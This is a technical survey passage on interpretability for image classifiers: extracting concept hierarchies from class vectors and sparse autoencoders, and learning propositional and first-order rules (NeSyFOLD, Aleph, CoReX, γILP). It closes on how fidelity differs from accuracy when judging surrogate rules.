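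| Data set | Classes | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the tree | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 26% |

A larger tree gives more chances to choose the wrong branch. A balanced tree with 1,000 classes has about ten levels, so even if each choice were right 84% of the time, only about 17% of pictures would reach the correct class. Faithfulness also depends on the source of the vectors. On ImageNet, it was 38% for trees built from pictures and 6% for trees built from texts.

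This ratio compares total accuracies rather than answers to individual pictures, so it does not measure fidelity. Two methods can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

One remedy is to stop at a parent if neither child is similar enough to the picture. The program can then label a coach "vehicle" without choosing a kind of vehicle. On the three larger data sets, this brought the answers closer to the last correct point on their path through the tree, but not to the correct class in SUMO.

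### Comparing a tree with human ontologies

An extracted tree is *plausible* if it agrees with a human ontology. Schwalbe and colleagues score each edge by the length of the path from the parent down to the child in the ontology:

```
edge score = min(1, 1 / (0.5 × path length))
edge score = 0 if there is no path
```

| Edge in the extracted tree | Path in the ontology | Score |
|---|---|---|
| animal → mammal | 1 step | min(1, 2) = 1 |
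| animal → canine | 2 steps, through mammal | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| an edge that skips three levels | 4 steps | 0.5 |
| canine → equine | none, since horses are not dogs | 0 |

A tree's score is the average over its edges, which would be 0.625 for these four. The factor of 0.5 means skipping one level carries no penalty.

The canine example uses the parents' names, but the formula for a whole tree replaces each parent with the most specific ontology concept that covers all the classes below it. For birds and deer this might be "vertebrate", which has a path to both, so the misleading name "avifaunal" does not lower the score. If every concept in the ontology had only one parent, there would always be a path, because a concept that covers a group also covers every smaller group within it. The score therefore mostly measures how many levels the edges skip, and even a strange grouping can score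 fairly well.

Schwalbe and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility. Across 156 combinations of model, data set and type of class vector, accuracy correlated negatively with agreement with SUMO (−0.46), Yago (−0.30) and OpenCyc (−0.22).

But these correlations mix four very different data sets. On CUB, text vectors gave an accuracy of only 4% and a SUMO score of 0.98, perhaps because all the classes are birds and lie close together in a general ontology. On CIFAR-10, picture vectors gave 88% and 0.80. Such differences between data sets would produce a negative correlation even if the two measures were unrelated within each data set. When Schwalbe and colleagues compared the averages for each model, accuracy was a poor predictor of plausibility. The most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also had the highest scores for SUMO and Yago.

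They also compared trees from pictures with trees from texts. Picture vectors were 22 percentage points more accurate on average, while text vectors scored only 0.015 higher for plausibility. The trees were very different. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between a model's picture tree and its text tree was between 0.56 and 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes are about 0.54 apart. So a single model may not have just one hierarchy to extract.

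### Hierarchies from features that are active together

Sparse autoencoders are another source of hierarchies because they find features at different levels of detail. If "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket", its feature should be active whenever the racket feature is. The tennis feature can also be active without the racket feature, for example when a picture shows a tennis court but no racket, and this asymmetry shows which concept is the parent.

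The way SAEs learn can break this pattern. Suppose a network represents vegetables along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for onions, so that a carrot has activations (1, 0) and an onion has (1, 1). Two different pairs of features can rebuild both exactly:

| Features | Values for a carrot | Values for an onion | Sum for an onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegetable (1, 0) and onion (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
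| vegetable (1, 0) and onion (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The SAE's loss increases with the sum of the feature values, so training favours the second pair. The "vegetable" feature is then active for every vegetable except onions. This is called feature absorption, because the onion feature has absorbed the part of the vegetable feature that applies to onions. Training similarly favours the second pair in SAEs that instead limit the number of active features, since that pair uses one feature for an onion rather than two.

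Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, distinguish this *hard* absorption, where the parent switches off, from a *soft* form, where the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. An invented example with five pictures shows both:

| Picture | "Tennis" | "Tennis racket" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
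| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Picture 4 shows hard absorption, and pictures 1 to 3 show soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues measure such patterns with four scores:

| Score | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | When the child is active, how often is the parent active? | 3 of 4 |
| Dominance | When both are active, how often is the parent at least as strong? | 2 of 3 |
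| Refinement | When the parent is active, how often is at least one child active? | 3 of 4 |
| Correlation | When a child is active, do parent and child get stronger together? | −1, the opposite |

They do not expect perfect scores. An egg can be easier to recognise than the fact that it came from a chicken, so it is sometimes reasonable for a child concept to be stronger than its parent.

Three further requirements concern the meaning of the features. Each feature should stand for something coherent, measured by how similar the pictures that activate it are. A child should be more specific than its parent, so its pictures should be more alike. The children of one parent should also resemble each other. In a check against ImageNet's own class hierarchy, the specificity test gave the right direction for 94% of the edges.

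Most SAEs do not output a hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues built one from the features' activations on 500,000 pictures. They made feature i a parent of feature j if this number was at least 0.9:

```
C = sum of j's activations where i is also active
    / sum of all of j's activations
```

In the tennis example, C = (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 2.5 = 0.6, so the racket would not come under tennis. The threshold ensures a high implication score, but it also leaves out real hierarchies with a lot of hard absorption.

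They compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features. The table gives the results for CLIP's picture vectors.

| Type | How it learns | Features in the hierarchy | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the 64 strongest features for each picture | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | penalises activity differently in separate groups of features | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | the first 96 features must rebuild the vector alone, then the first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 2 |
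| ActMSAE | the strongest 64 must rebuild it alone, then the strongest 128, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | picks features one by one, each to explain what is still missing | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | has 361 general features with 16 narrower ones each | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies therefore had only two levels. MP-SAE had no hierarchy because the way it picks features makes similar ones less likely to be active together. H-SAE had a complete hierarchy by design, but many of its child features did not represent anything recognisable, and they were usually less specific than their parents.

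ActMSAE came closest to a deep hierarchy. Its first two levels differed clearly in specificity, but the levels below that hardly differed. About 1,700 of its features were active on largely the same pictures as their closest sibling, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates.

Soft absorption occurred in every type that produced a hierarchy. The average correlation between parents and children was positive, but each type had many groups in which it was negative. Two other picture encoders showed similar trends, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from how SAEs learn.

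Some of the groups in ActMSAE's hierarchy are surprising. One feature for birds had angels among its children, probably because of their wings. Another, named "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look very different, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and the word "pool" appears in the captions of both. The hierarchy also placed eggs under chickens. Grandien and colleagues allow this because they count a specific aspect of something as its child, but an egg is not a kind of chicken, so the edge cannot be used as an is_a fact.

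### Kinds and parts in picture patches

Features of a whole picture can be active together because the things they represent often appear in the same scene. If most cows in the data stand in fields, "field" could become the parent of "cow". *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by computing C over small patches instead of whole pictures, because a patch that shows a cow's back usually contains little of the field.

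The SAE has 8,192 features, and a patch can activate about 12 of them. Some of the resulting relations link a concept to its kinds, and others link it to its parts. For example, "turtle" can be the parent of both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell", because patches that show either also show a turtle. A rule learner that treated both edges as is_a would infer that a shell is a turtle. Comparing the image areas that features cover might distinguish kinds from parts, since a leatherback feature should cover the whole animal and a shell feature only part of it.

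Five people rated each of about 1,000 concept pairs, and they considered most of them mostly or fully related. A language model then judged which concept in each pair was broader. For pairs of related and consistent concepts, the model agreed with CFM's direction in 80% of cases. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but about one in five of these relations would still be wrong if a rule learner used them as background knowledge.

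Wittenmayer and colleagues argue that relations between concepts should come from the data, because a hierarchy imposed from outside may not match the model's representations. The relations also help name features. A feature for a fine detail often contains only what its broader parent feature leaves out, so the method adds the parent's vector to the child's before looking for the closest word.

### Overlapping features in a language model

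A tree gives each concept one parent, but two features may overlap without either containing the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each SAE feature as the set of inputs that activate it. It arranges these sets and their overlaps in a lattice, a structure in which one set can lie directly inside several others.

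A test of this on 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B used an indisputable hierarchy, in which every word piece that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each prefix, the test took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of its word pieces, and checked whether the feature for "st" lay within the feature for "s".

Only 0.8% of 58,104 prefix pairs were strictly nested. In 39% of the pairs, both prefixes led to the same feature, and in 29% neither feature lay within the other. One reason is that many features responded to a letter anywhere near the start of a word, not just to the first letter, so "tw" could be placed under "w" instead of "t".

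In one example of absorption, an SAE's feature for "s" missed 682 word pieces that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st". But the "st" feature also responded to "estanding", which does not begin with "s". Almost none of the absorbing features were contained in the letter feature whose word pieces they absorbed, and about half of the word pieces that activated them began with other letters. In these cases, researchers expected a parent and child because of a human hierarchy, but the SAE had two overlapping features.

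Zhang and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without starting from human ones. For each feature, they found the most selective feature that was also active on at least 70% of the same word pieces. When this broader feature was active on less than 1% of all word pieces, it was a true is-a parent in 70% of cases, as with news media for Reuters and CNN. But 87% of features had only a much broader one above them.

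They also trained SAEs on artificial data, using points in a plane that formed overlapping groups with no hierarchy. Features chosen for a group near the centre covered 92–95% of the neighbouring group further out, while features chosen for the outer group covered only 70–73% of the inner one. A program could mistake this asymmetry for a parent-child relation, although it came only from the groups' positions.

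### Departures from human taxonomies

When an extracted hierarchy disagrees with an ontology, the cause can be the extraction, the network or the ontology. The name "avifaunal" for a group of birds and deer may be an artefact, since the procedure has to join every class to something and give every group a different name. A researcher can test this by repeating the extraction with other pictures, another clustering method or another type of SAE. A group that appears in only one of these extractions is weak evidence about the network.

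The "pool" group has a plausible cause in CLIP's training, so it is a finding about the model. Whether it is also a fault depends on the task. The group could help someone searching for pictures with the word "pool", but a system that checks swimming pools for safety should not confuse them with billiard tables. It may also make sense for a classifier that sorts animals by appearance to put dolphins near sharks, although an ontology places dolphins with mammals.

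Human ontologies are not a neutral standard either, since the same trees scored about 0.78 on average against Yago and 0.88 against SUMO and OpenCyc. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest using models to extend or correct ontologies, but each change would need independent evidence, because a model could have learned the grouping from a bias in its data.

If a disagreement is a fault, it may be possible to correct it, but doing so may reduce accuracy. Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to move CIFAR-10's picture vectors towards a different hierarchy, with two classes swapped. This lowered accuracy by about 10 to 20 percentage points in the four models they tested. The new hierarchy was deliberately wrong, so a sensible correction might lower accuracy less.

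The choice of hierarchy for rules depends on their purpose. If the rules are meant to be true of cats and animals, they should come from an ontology, with a check that the network's concepts fit it. Reproducing the network's mistakes may instead require the network's own groups, including "pool".

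## Learning rules from concepts and relations

A rule learner takes facts about many pictures and a label for each, and searches for conditions on the facts that predict the labels. If the labels come from a network, the rules describe how the network classifies the pictures. The simplest facts record only which concepts are present in a picture, which is enough to learn propositional rules.

### NeSyFOLD

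Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extract propositional rules from the last convolutional layer of a CNN. They first reduce each filter's activation map to a yes or a no:

```
a = √(sum of the squared activations in the filter's map)
θ = 0.6 · (mean of a over the training pictures)
  + 0.7 · (standard deviation of a over the training pictures)

the filter is "active" in a picture if a > θ
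```

Suppose a filter has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four training pictures. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the threshold is 3.97 and the filter is active in the last two pictures. Doing this for every filter gives a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each picture and a column for each filter. The table does not show that the filter responded more strongly to the fourth picture than to the third.

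A program called FOLD-SE-M then learns rules with exceptions from this table. For example, suppose it has to predict which animals fly, and the data contain eight flying birds, two penguins and several mammals that can't fly. The condition "bird" covers all eight flying animals, but also the two penguins. A setting limits the number of such false positives relative to the true positives, and 2 to 8 may be acceptable. The program then swaps the two groups, treats the penguins as the positive examples, and looks for a condition that separates them from the flying birds:

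```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- penguin(X).
```

Here ab1 stands for "abnormal", and "not" holds whenever the program cannot derive the condition that follows it. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Another setting rules out conditions that cover too few examples.

For pictures, the conditions are filter numbers at first:

```
target(X, '2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

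This means that picture X belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is inactive, filter 54 is active and the exception does not apply. Once the filters are labelled with concepts, the same rule might classify a picture as a bathroom if it shows a bathtub and no bed, unless the exception applies. The program tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies.

To label a filter, Padalkar and colleagues take the ten pictures with the highest values of a and compare the areas that the filter highlights with human-annotated masks. A concept's score is the share of the highlighted pixels that show it. Suppose a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, its label combines cabinets and doors. Unlike the usual IoU, this score ignores how much of the concept lies outside the highlighted area, which gives large concepts an advantage. For example,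 a wall that fills most of a picture could score well for almost any filter.

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, also object that the labelling leaves out the exceptions. A labelled rule still contains "ab1", which the reader has to look up.

### Size and fidelity

The table compares NeSyFOLD with *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), an earlier system that also learns rules from yes-or-no filter values. Each cell gives the fidelity, followed by the total number of conditions in the rules. The last column is for networks retrained with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class depend on only a few filters.

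| Pictures | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 |

With ten kinds of room, the rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the pictures. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes need more filters, so reducing each filter's output to yes or no loses more information. The network was also only 70% accurate, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the network for traffic signs was 98% accurate and its rules still matched it on only 75% of pictures.

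Retraining makes the rules much shorter and usually a little more faithful. However, the rules then describe the retrained network, so someone who wants to understand a network already in use cannot rely on them.

### Rules for vision transformers

A vision transformer has no filters to switch between yes and no. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replace its final layer with a new layer of 128 units, each of which outputs a number z between 0 and 1. They train the model with three aims:

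- Pictures from the same class should produce similar outputs, and pictures from different classes should produce different ones.
- Each output should be close to 0 or 1.
- Most outputs should be close to 0.

For the second aim, the training loss includes the entropy of each output:

```
entropy = −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z)
```

This is 0.69 for z = 0.5, 0.33 for z = 0.9 and 0.06 for z = 0.99, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1. Rounding them afterwards therefore loses little information. FOLD-SE-M learns the rules from the rounded outputs.

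The resulting rule sets had about 12 conditions on average, compared with 36 for NeSyFOLD after retraining. Their average accuracy was 98%, compared with 93% for an ordinary vision transformer. Padalkar and Gupta do not report the rules' fidelity to the ordinary transformer. The rules are the last step of the new model, so they are not a surrogate for the ordinary transformer.

Three rules were enough to sort bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with 99% accuracy. In words:

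```
1. bedroom  if "bed"
2. bathroom if not "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range"
3. kitchen  if "refrigerator"
```

The long name in rule 2 is the label of a single unit. The program reaches rule 2 only if rule 1 has failed. Read on its own, rule 2 looks odd because a bedroom has no refrigerator either.

The labels are not always accurate. Padalkar and Gupta found that the unit called "bed" responded to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. The training also deliberately gave all pictures of a class similar outputs, and in six of the seven data sets the average number of rules equalled the number of classes, so even a unit called "bed" could be a detector for bedrooms in general. The rule "bedroom if bed" would then restate the classifier's decision without explaining it.

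### Same parts, different arrangement

NeSyFOLD's table has no information about positions. If a filter's map has a single activation of 3, the value of a is 3 whether that activation is in the top left corner or the bottom right. A normal Picasso face and a scrambled one both contain two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so they have the same row in a table of these concepts:

| Picture | Eye | Nose | Mouth |
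|---|---|---|---|
| Normal face | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled face | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No program can learn a rule that separates two identical rows.

NeSyFOLD might still sort the Picasso faces correctly, because a filter in a late layer can have a receptive field that covers both the nose and the mouth. If such a filter responds only when the nose is above the mouth, its column in the table will differ between the two classes. But the labelling step compares the filter with masks of objects, so it would label the filter "nose" or "nose, mouth", and the rules would omit the arrangement they depend on.

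Another solution is to tie each proposition to a location. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) does this for 3 × 3 boards, where a separate proposition records the symbol in each cell. A rule about Picasso faces could similarly require a nose in the middle and a mouth below it, which would work as long as every face is in the same position.

Propositional rules become impractical when faces can move. On a 3 × 3 grid, a nose can be in a higher row than a mouth in 27 ways, and a propositional rule has to cover each of these pairs of cells. The 14 × 14 grid of VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 17,836 such pairs. A first-order rule needs only the condition that the nose is above the mouth.

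Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues ran into this problem in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (December 2025), where they learned rules whose conditions refer to pixels or small patches at fixed positions. They needed especially many rules for CIFAR-10, mainly because its animals and vehicles appear at different positions, angles and sizes.

Some recent systems stay with propositional rules because relations are hard to detect. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to list simple visual concepts in each training picture. It leaves out relations, citing studies from 2023 in which such models recognised attributes much better than relations.

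### How Aleph learns a first-order rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) looks for rules that, together with background facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Aleph, an ILP program that researchers have used to explain image networks, works in a loop:

1. Choose a positive example that no rule covers yet. Stop if there is none.
2. Build the most specific rule that covers this example, using every available fact about it.
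3. Search for a more general rule by leaving out some of the conditions. Keep the one that best separates the positive from the negative examples.
4. Set aside all positive examples that the new rule covers, and return to step 1.

This invented example has two correct faces and two scrambled ones. Each picture has only one eye to keep the example short. Every part is top_of all the parts below it.

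| Picture | Parts from top to bottom | Sideways relation |
|---|---|---|
| face1 | eye, nose, mouth | eye left_of nose |
| face2 | eye, nose, mouth | none |
| mixed1 | eye, mouth, nose | eye left_of mouth |
| mixed2 | nose, eye, mouth | nose left_of eye |

In face2, the eye is almost directly above the nose, so it does not count as left of it.

Suppose Aleph chooses face1. It collects the facts about this picture and replaces the names of the picture and its parts with variables:

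```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, eye),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, nose),
           contains(F, C), isa(C, mouth),
           top_of(A, B), top_of(A, C), top_of(B, C),
           left_of(A, B).
```

This rule is too specific because its last condition excludes face2, so Aleph tries rules with fewer conditions. Suppose it scores each rule by the number of correct faces the rule covers minus the number of scrambled faces it covers.

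| Conditions | Correct faces covered | Scrambled faces covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the above | face1 | none | 1 |
| There is a nose and a mouth | both | both | 0 |
| The eye is left of the nose | face1 | none | 1 |
| The nose is above the mouth | both | mixed2 | 1 |
| The eye is above the nose | both | mixed1 | 1 |
| The eye is above the nose, and the nose is above the mouth | both | none | 2 |
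| Something is above the nose, and the nose is above something | both | none | 2 |

The last two rules both separate the faces perfectly. If Aleph chooses shorter rules over longer ones, it will keep the last one, which doesn't include the eye or the mouth. This rule covers both correct faces, so no positive examples remain and the loop ends. If Aleph had instead kept "the eye is left of the nose", it would have gone back to step 1 with face2 to learn another rule.

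The chosen rule fits all four pictures but is wrong for faces in general, because it would accept a picture with the mouth at the top, the nose in the middle and the eye at the bottom. Aleph makes a rule only as precise as the negative examples require, so adding that picture to them would force the program to include another part in the rule. The result could be "something is above the nose, and the nose is above the mouth", which has the same form as the rule Rabold and colleagues obtained for VGG-16.

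Aleph can have many possible rules to search. The most specific rule for face1 has 10 conditions, which can be combined in 1,024 ways, although many combinations make no sense. A real picture with hundreds of concepts can have tens of thousands of relations, so Aleph can test only some of the combinations.

### The Picasso study

Rabold and colleagues tested whether this procedure could describe a trained CNN. They made the Picasso faces from photographs of faces, covering the eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture and then pasting in features from other photographs. Correct and scrambled faces both contain pasted features, so traces of the pasting don't distinguish the two classes. If the eyes are interchangeable, two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 ways, only one of them correct.

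Rabold and colleagues took an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNeXt-50 that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, and trained only their later layers on 18,002 pictures of faces, half of them correct. All three networks exceeded 99% accuracy after one pass through the data.

Rabold and colleagues then trained detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on the activations of several layers. They had 500 pictures with masks and kept 48 for testing. For each concept and layer, they trained 15 concept vectors and averaged them. The best detectors all had an IoU above 0.22. In VGG-16, the IoU for eyes was 0.35. They attribute these modest scores partly to the low resolution of the activation maps.

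To learn the rules, they chose 100 test pictures, labelled with the network's classification instead of the true class. For each label, they took the 50 pictures for which the network's confidence was closest to 0.5, the border between the classes. These pictures should be the most useful because they show which small differences change the classification. But most confidences were so far from 0.5 that the selection also included some pictures with confidences of 0 and 1.

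Aleph found one rule for each network. All three required a nose and a mouth, plus the following conditions:

| Network | Further conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | the nose is above the mouth, and something is above the nose | 99.60% |
| ResNeXt-50 | the same | 99.75% |
| AlexNet | something is above the nose and to the left of it, and also above the mouth | 99.05% |

With only four places for the features and a typical spacing between them, AlexNet's rule and the rule for the other two networks pick out the same arrangement. The rules could differ because of errors in AlexNet's masks or the order in which Aleph searched, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AlexNet recognises faces differently.

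Rabold and colleagues measured fidelity on all 1,998 test pictures, including the 100 from which they had learned the rules. This overlap hardly affects the result. AlexNet's rule disagreed with the network on about 19 pictures, and even if all 19 were among the other 1,898, fidelity on those 1,898 would still be 99.0%.

The method depended on having the right three concepts. Rabold and colleagues note that a network may base its decisions on something else, in which case the rules could fit it poorly. They suggest either starting with many more concepts, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant ones, or taking the concepts from the network itself.

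### CoReX

Finzel and colleagues took the concepts from the network in 2024 with CoReX, which treats every filter in the last convolutional layer as a possible concept. CoReX works as follows:

1. Compute each filter's relevance for the label with Concept Relevance Propagation, and keep the filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold.
2. Find the area of the picture to which this relevance belongs, and draw a polygon around it.
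3. Compute spatial relations between the polygons.
4. Give these facts to Aleph, along with the network's labels, and learn rules for one class against another.

Each fact also records whether the concept counted for or against the label. For example, a rule could require a spout to the right of a handle, both with positive relevance. The rules identify filters by number until a person looks at pictures and names the filters.

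Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on Picasso faces, photographs of women and men, teapots and vases, and slides of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. They used a ResNet-50 for the slides and VGG-16 networks for everything else. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100% in all ten experiments.

These figures do not show how well the rules would work on other pictures. Finzel and colleagues learned one set of rules from pictures used to train the network and another from pictures new to it. They appear to have measured each set's fidelity on the same pictures from which they had learned it. The reported values fit this. For example, the first set of Picasso rules was learned from 500 pictures, and its fidelity of 98.6% corresponds to exactly 493 of them. In their results, "train" and "test" therefore refer to the network's data, not to the rules.

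High fidelity is easy to reach on such pictures. Aleph keeps adding rules until it has covered every positive example, and if it cannot find a general rule for an example, it adds the example itself to the list of rules. Boutay and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which fidelity on the training pictures is 100% by construction.

The rules for the Picasso faces do look fragmented. Rabold and colleagues needed a single rule with three concepts, while the rules CoReX learned from the new pictures used 31 filters. The rule that covered the most pictures, which required one filter's area to be above another's, applied to only 62 of the 250 that the network had labelled as faces. Rules like this may correctly describe some faces, but together they are hardly easier to read than the network's activations.

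### Popper and the information in the facts

Finzel and colleagues also tried a newer ILP program, Popper. It generates a possible rule, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to narrow the search. For instance, if a rule covers no positive examples, adding conditions cannot help, so Popper skips all more specific versions of that rule. It also combines rules that each cover some positive examples and no negative ones.

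Popper ran for up to 30 minutes per experiment, with two search settings. Its fidelity was only 85–89% on the Picasso faces, but at least 99% on most of the other data.

Surprisingly, with one of the settings, Popper learned rules for the new photographs of women and men that used only three concepts but matched the network on all 400 pictures, including the 57 it had misclassified. This would be remarkable if the facts recorded only where eyes, hair and mouths are.

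A likely reason is that CoReX's facts already include information about the network's decision, because a filter's relevance depends on how the later layers turn its activation into a score. A rule that uses positive and negative relevance can therefore predict the label more easily than one that uses only the presence and position of concepts. Such a rule is useful for describing a decision the network has already made, but it cannot classify a new picture without first running the network on it.

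### Removing the filters that appear in the rules

Finzel and colleagues set filters to zero to check whether the network uses the concepts in the rules. They first zeroed only the filters whose relevance was too low to be included in the facts. Then they also zeroed the filters that appeared in the rules and measured the network's F1 score again.

| Pictures | Filters in the rules | F1 without the irrelevant filters | F1 after also removing the filters in the rules |
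|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso faces, test | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women against men, test | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots against vases, training | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancerous against healthy tissue, test | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The effect on the Picasso faces is larger than it looks. A classifier that called every picture a face would find all the faces and be right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The network may therefore no longer be able to tell the two classes apart.

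For the teapots, removing the 10 filters changed nothing. The network still had 488 other filters that CoReX had classified as relevant, and these were evidently enough. The rules matched the network's output on 99.7% of the pictures even though they referred to filters that the network didn't need. Those 10 filters might still contribute to its decisions when they are present.

Finzel and colleagues do not report removing 31 other relevant filters for comparison. Doing so might have had a similar effect, so we can't tell whether the filters in the Picasso rules were especially important.

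The rules helped find unusual pictures. The largest group of photographs labelled as women matched a rule that Finzel and colleagues translate as "eyes above a smiling mouth", which suggests that the network may have learned to treat smiling as a sign of a woman. In another group, one of the concepts was a mark at the border of the picture. When Finzel and colleagues ran Aleph again without this concept, the new rules covered all the previous examples except one picture with such a mark.

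This correction changed the rules but not the network. It shows that different sets of rules can fit the same network almost equally well, so the concepts in any one set are not necessarily the ones that matter most.

### Neural networks that learn first-order rules

Someone or something has to supply Aleph with facts that use names such as "nose" or at least "filter 407". *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà et al., April 2026) presents γILP, which learns first-order rules from pictures of unlabelled objects. An encoder turns each object into a vector, and a clustering step groups similar vectors. A small neural network then learns which combinations of clusters predict the label.

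The layers of this network imitate logical rules. Let x be a list of conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
r      = max(0, Mx − d) / (1 − d)
output = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…
```

The weights in each row of M add up to 1, and d is a fixed number. Suppose a row has weights of 0.5 for two conditions and 0 for all others, and d is 0.5. If both conditions are true, r is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. If only one is true, r is 0. The row therefore works like "and". The second formula works like "or", because the output is 1 if any r value is 1.

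Training can adjust these weights gradually, as in any other neural network, and improve the clusters at the same time. A program then reads each rule from the weights above a threshold. Aleph, by contrast, tests separate rules and cannot pass a correction back to the step that produced the concepts.

γILP can also learn a rule before anyone has named the relation in it. Gao and colleagues tested this with Kandinsky patterns, which are artificial pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. In one task, a picture is positive if it contains two pairs of objects. Both pairs consist of objects with the same shape, but one pair also shares a colour and the other does not. γILP learned rules of the form "positive if p(X, Y)", where p had no meaning yet. A language model then looked at objects from the clusters for X and Y and described p as "same shape, different colours".

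This rule is incomplete because it leaves out the pair that shares a colour, so it covers all the positive pictures but also some negative ones. The best of ten runs was 75% accurate, compared with 67% for GPT-5 and 63% for a vision transformer, which learned from the same 30 pictures. With only 30 test pictures, the difference between 75% and 67% is two or three pictures. On two simpler tasks, finding a red object and finding a triangle, γILP's best accuracy was 100%.

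In another experiment, the objects were handwritten digits and the relations between them had names, but γILP did not know which digit was which. It learned complete rules for "even", "odd", "less than" and "predecessor". It did not find the full rules for multiples of three and five. The rule for three has to state that X is a multiple of three if Y is one and X comes three steps after Y:

```
fizz(X) :- fizz(Y), succ(Y, Z1), succ(Z1, Z2), succ(Z2, X).
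```

This takes four variables. The rule for five takes six variables, which was too many for γILP to learn in the time available. GPT-5 learned all of these rules.

γILP solves a different problem from the Picasso study and CoReX. Its rules describe the pictures and their correct labels, so they are not explanations of a classifier that somebody has already trained. Gao and colleagues also leave spatial information for future work, so γILP has not yet learned rules like the one for faces from pictures alone.

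All the perfectly clear relational rules here come from artificial data, such as Picasso faces, Kandinsky patterns and digits. Delvecchio and colleagues found that researchers who combine neural networks with logic often design simple tasks to suit the features of a new method, and they consider such tasks unsuitable for comparing methods. The Picasso faces are a reasonable test of whether a program can learn a rule about arrangement, because only arrangement separates the classes. In ordinary photographs, the classifier may use arrangement, texture, background or all three, and the rule learner cannot determine which relations are worth including.

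## Judging a rule and choosing between probes, concept vectors and rules

The rules for the Picasso faces matched three networks on more than 99% of pictures, and CoReX's rules did about as well on several other data sets. To judge these figures, we need to know how well a rule would match the network if the rule had nothing to do with how the network works.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A rule's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the correct labels, and its fidelity is the share that match the network's answers. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 pictures into two classes and gets 950 right. Here are the counts for two invented rules.

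| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Network and rule both right | 940 | 905 |
| Only the network right | 10 | 45 |
| Only the rule right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the rule | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| Fidelity | 94.5% | 94.5% |

With two classes, the network and a rule agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the two rules have the same fidelity. Rule A classifies better, but rule B describes this network better because it makes 40 of the network's 50 mistakes, while rule A makes only 5.

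A rule that is always right would agree with the network on the 950 pictures that the network gets right, so its fidelity would be 95%, higher than that of rule A or rule B. A perfectly correct rule's fidelity always equals the network's accuracy, so the figures for the Picasso rules are weak evidence about the inside of the networks.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss the behaviour that gives a network its advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates followed their network's outputs closely but predicted the true values less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

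### Agreement on errors and other checks

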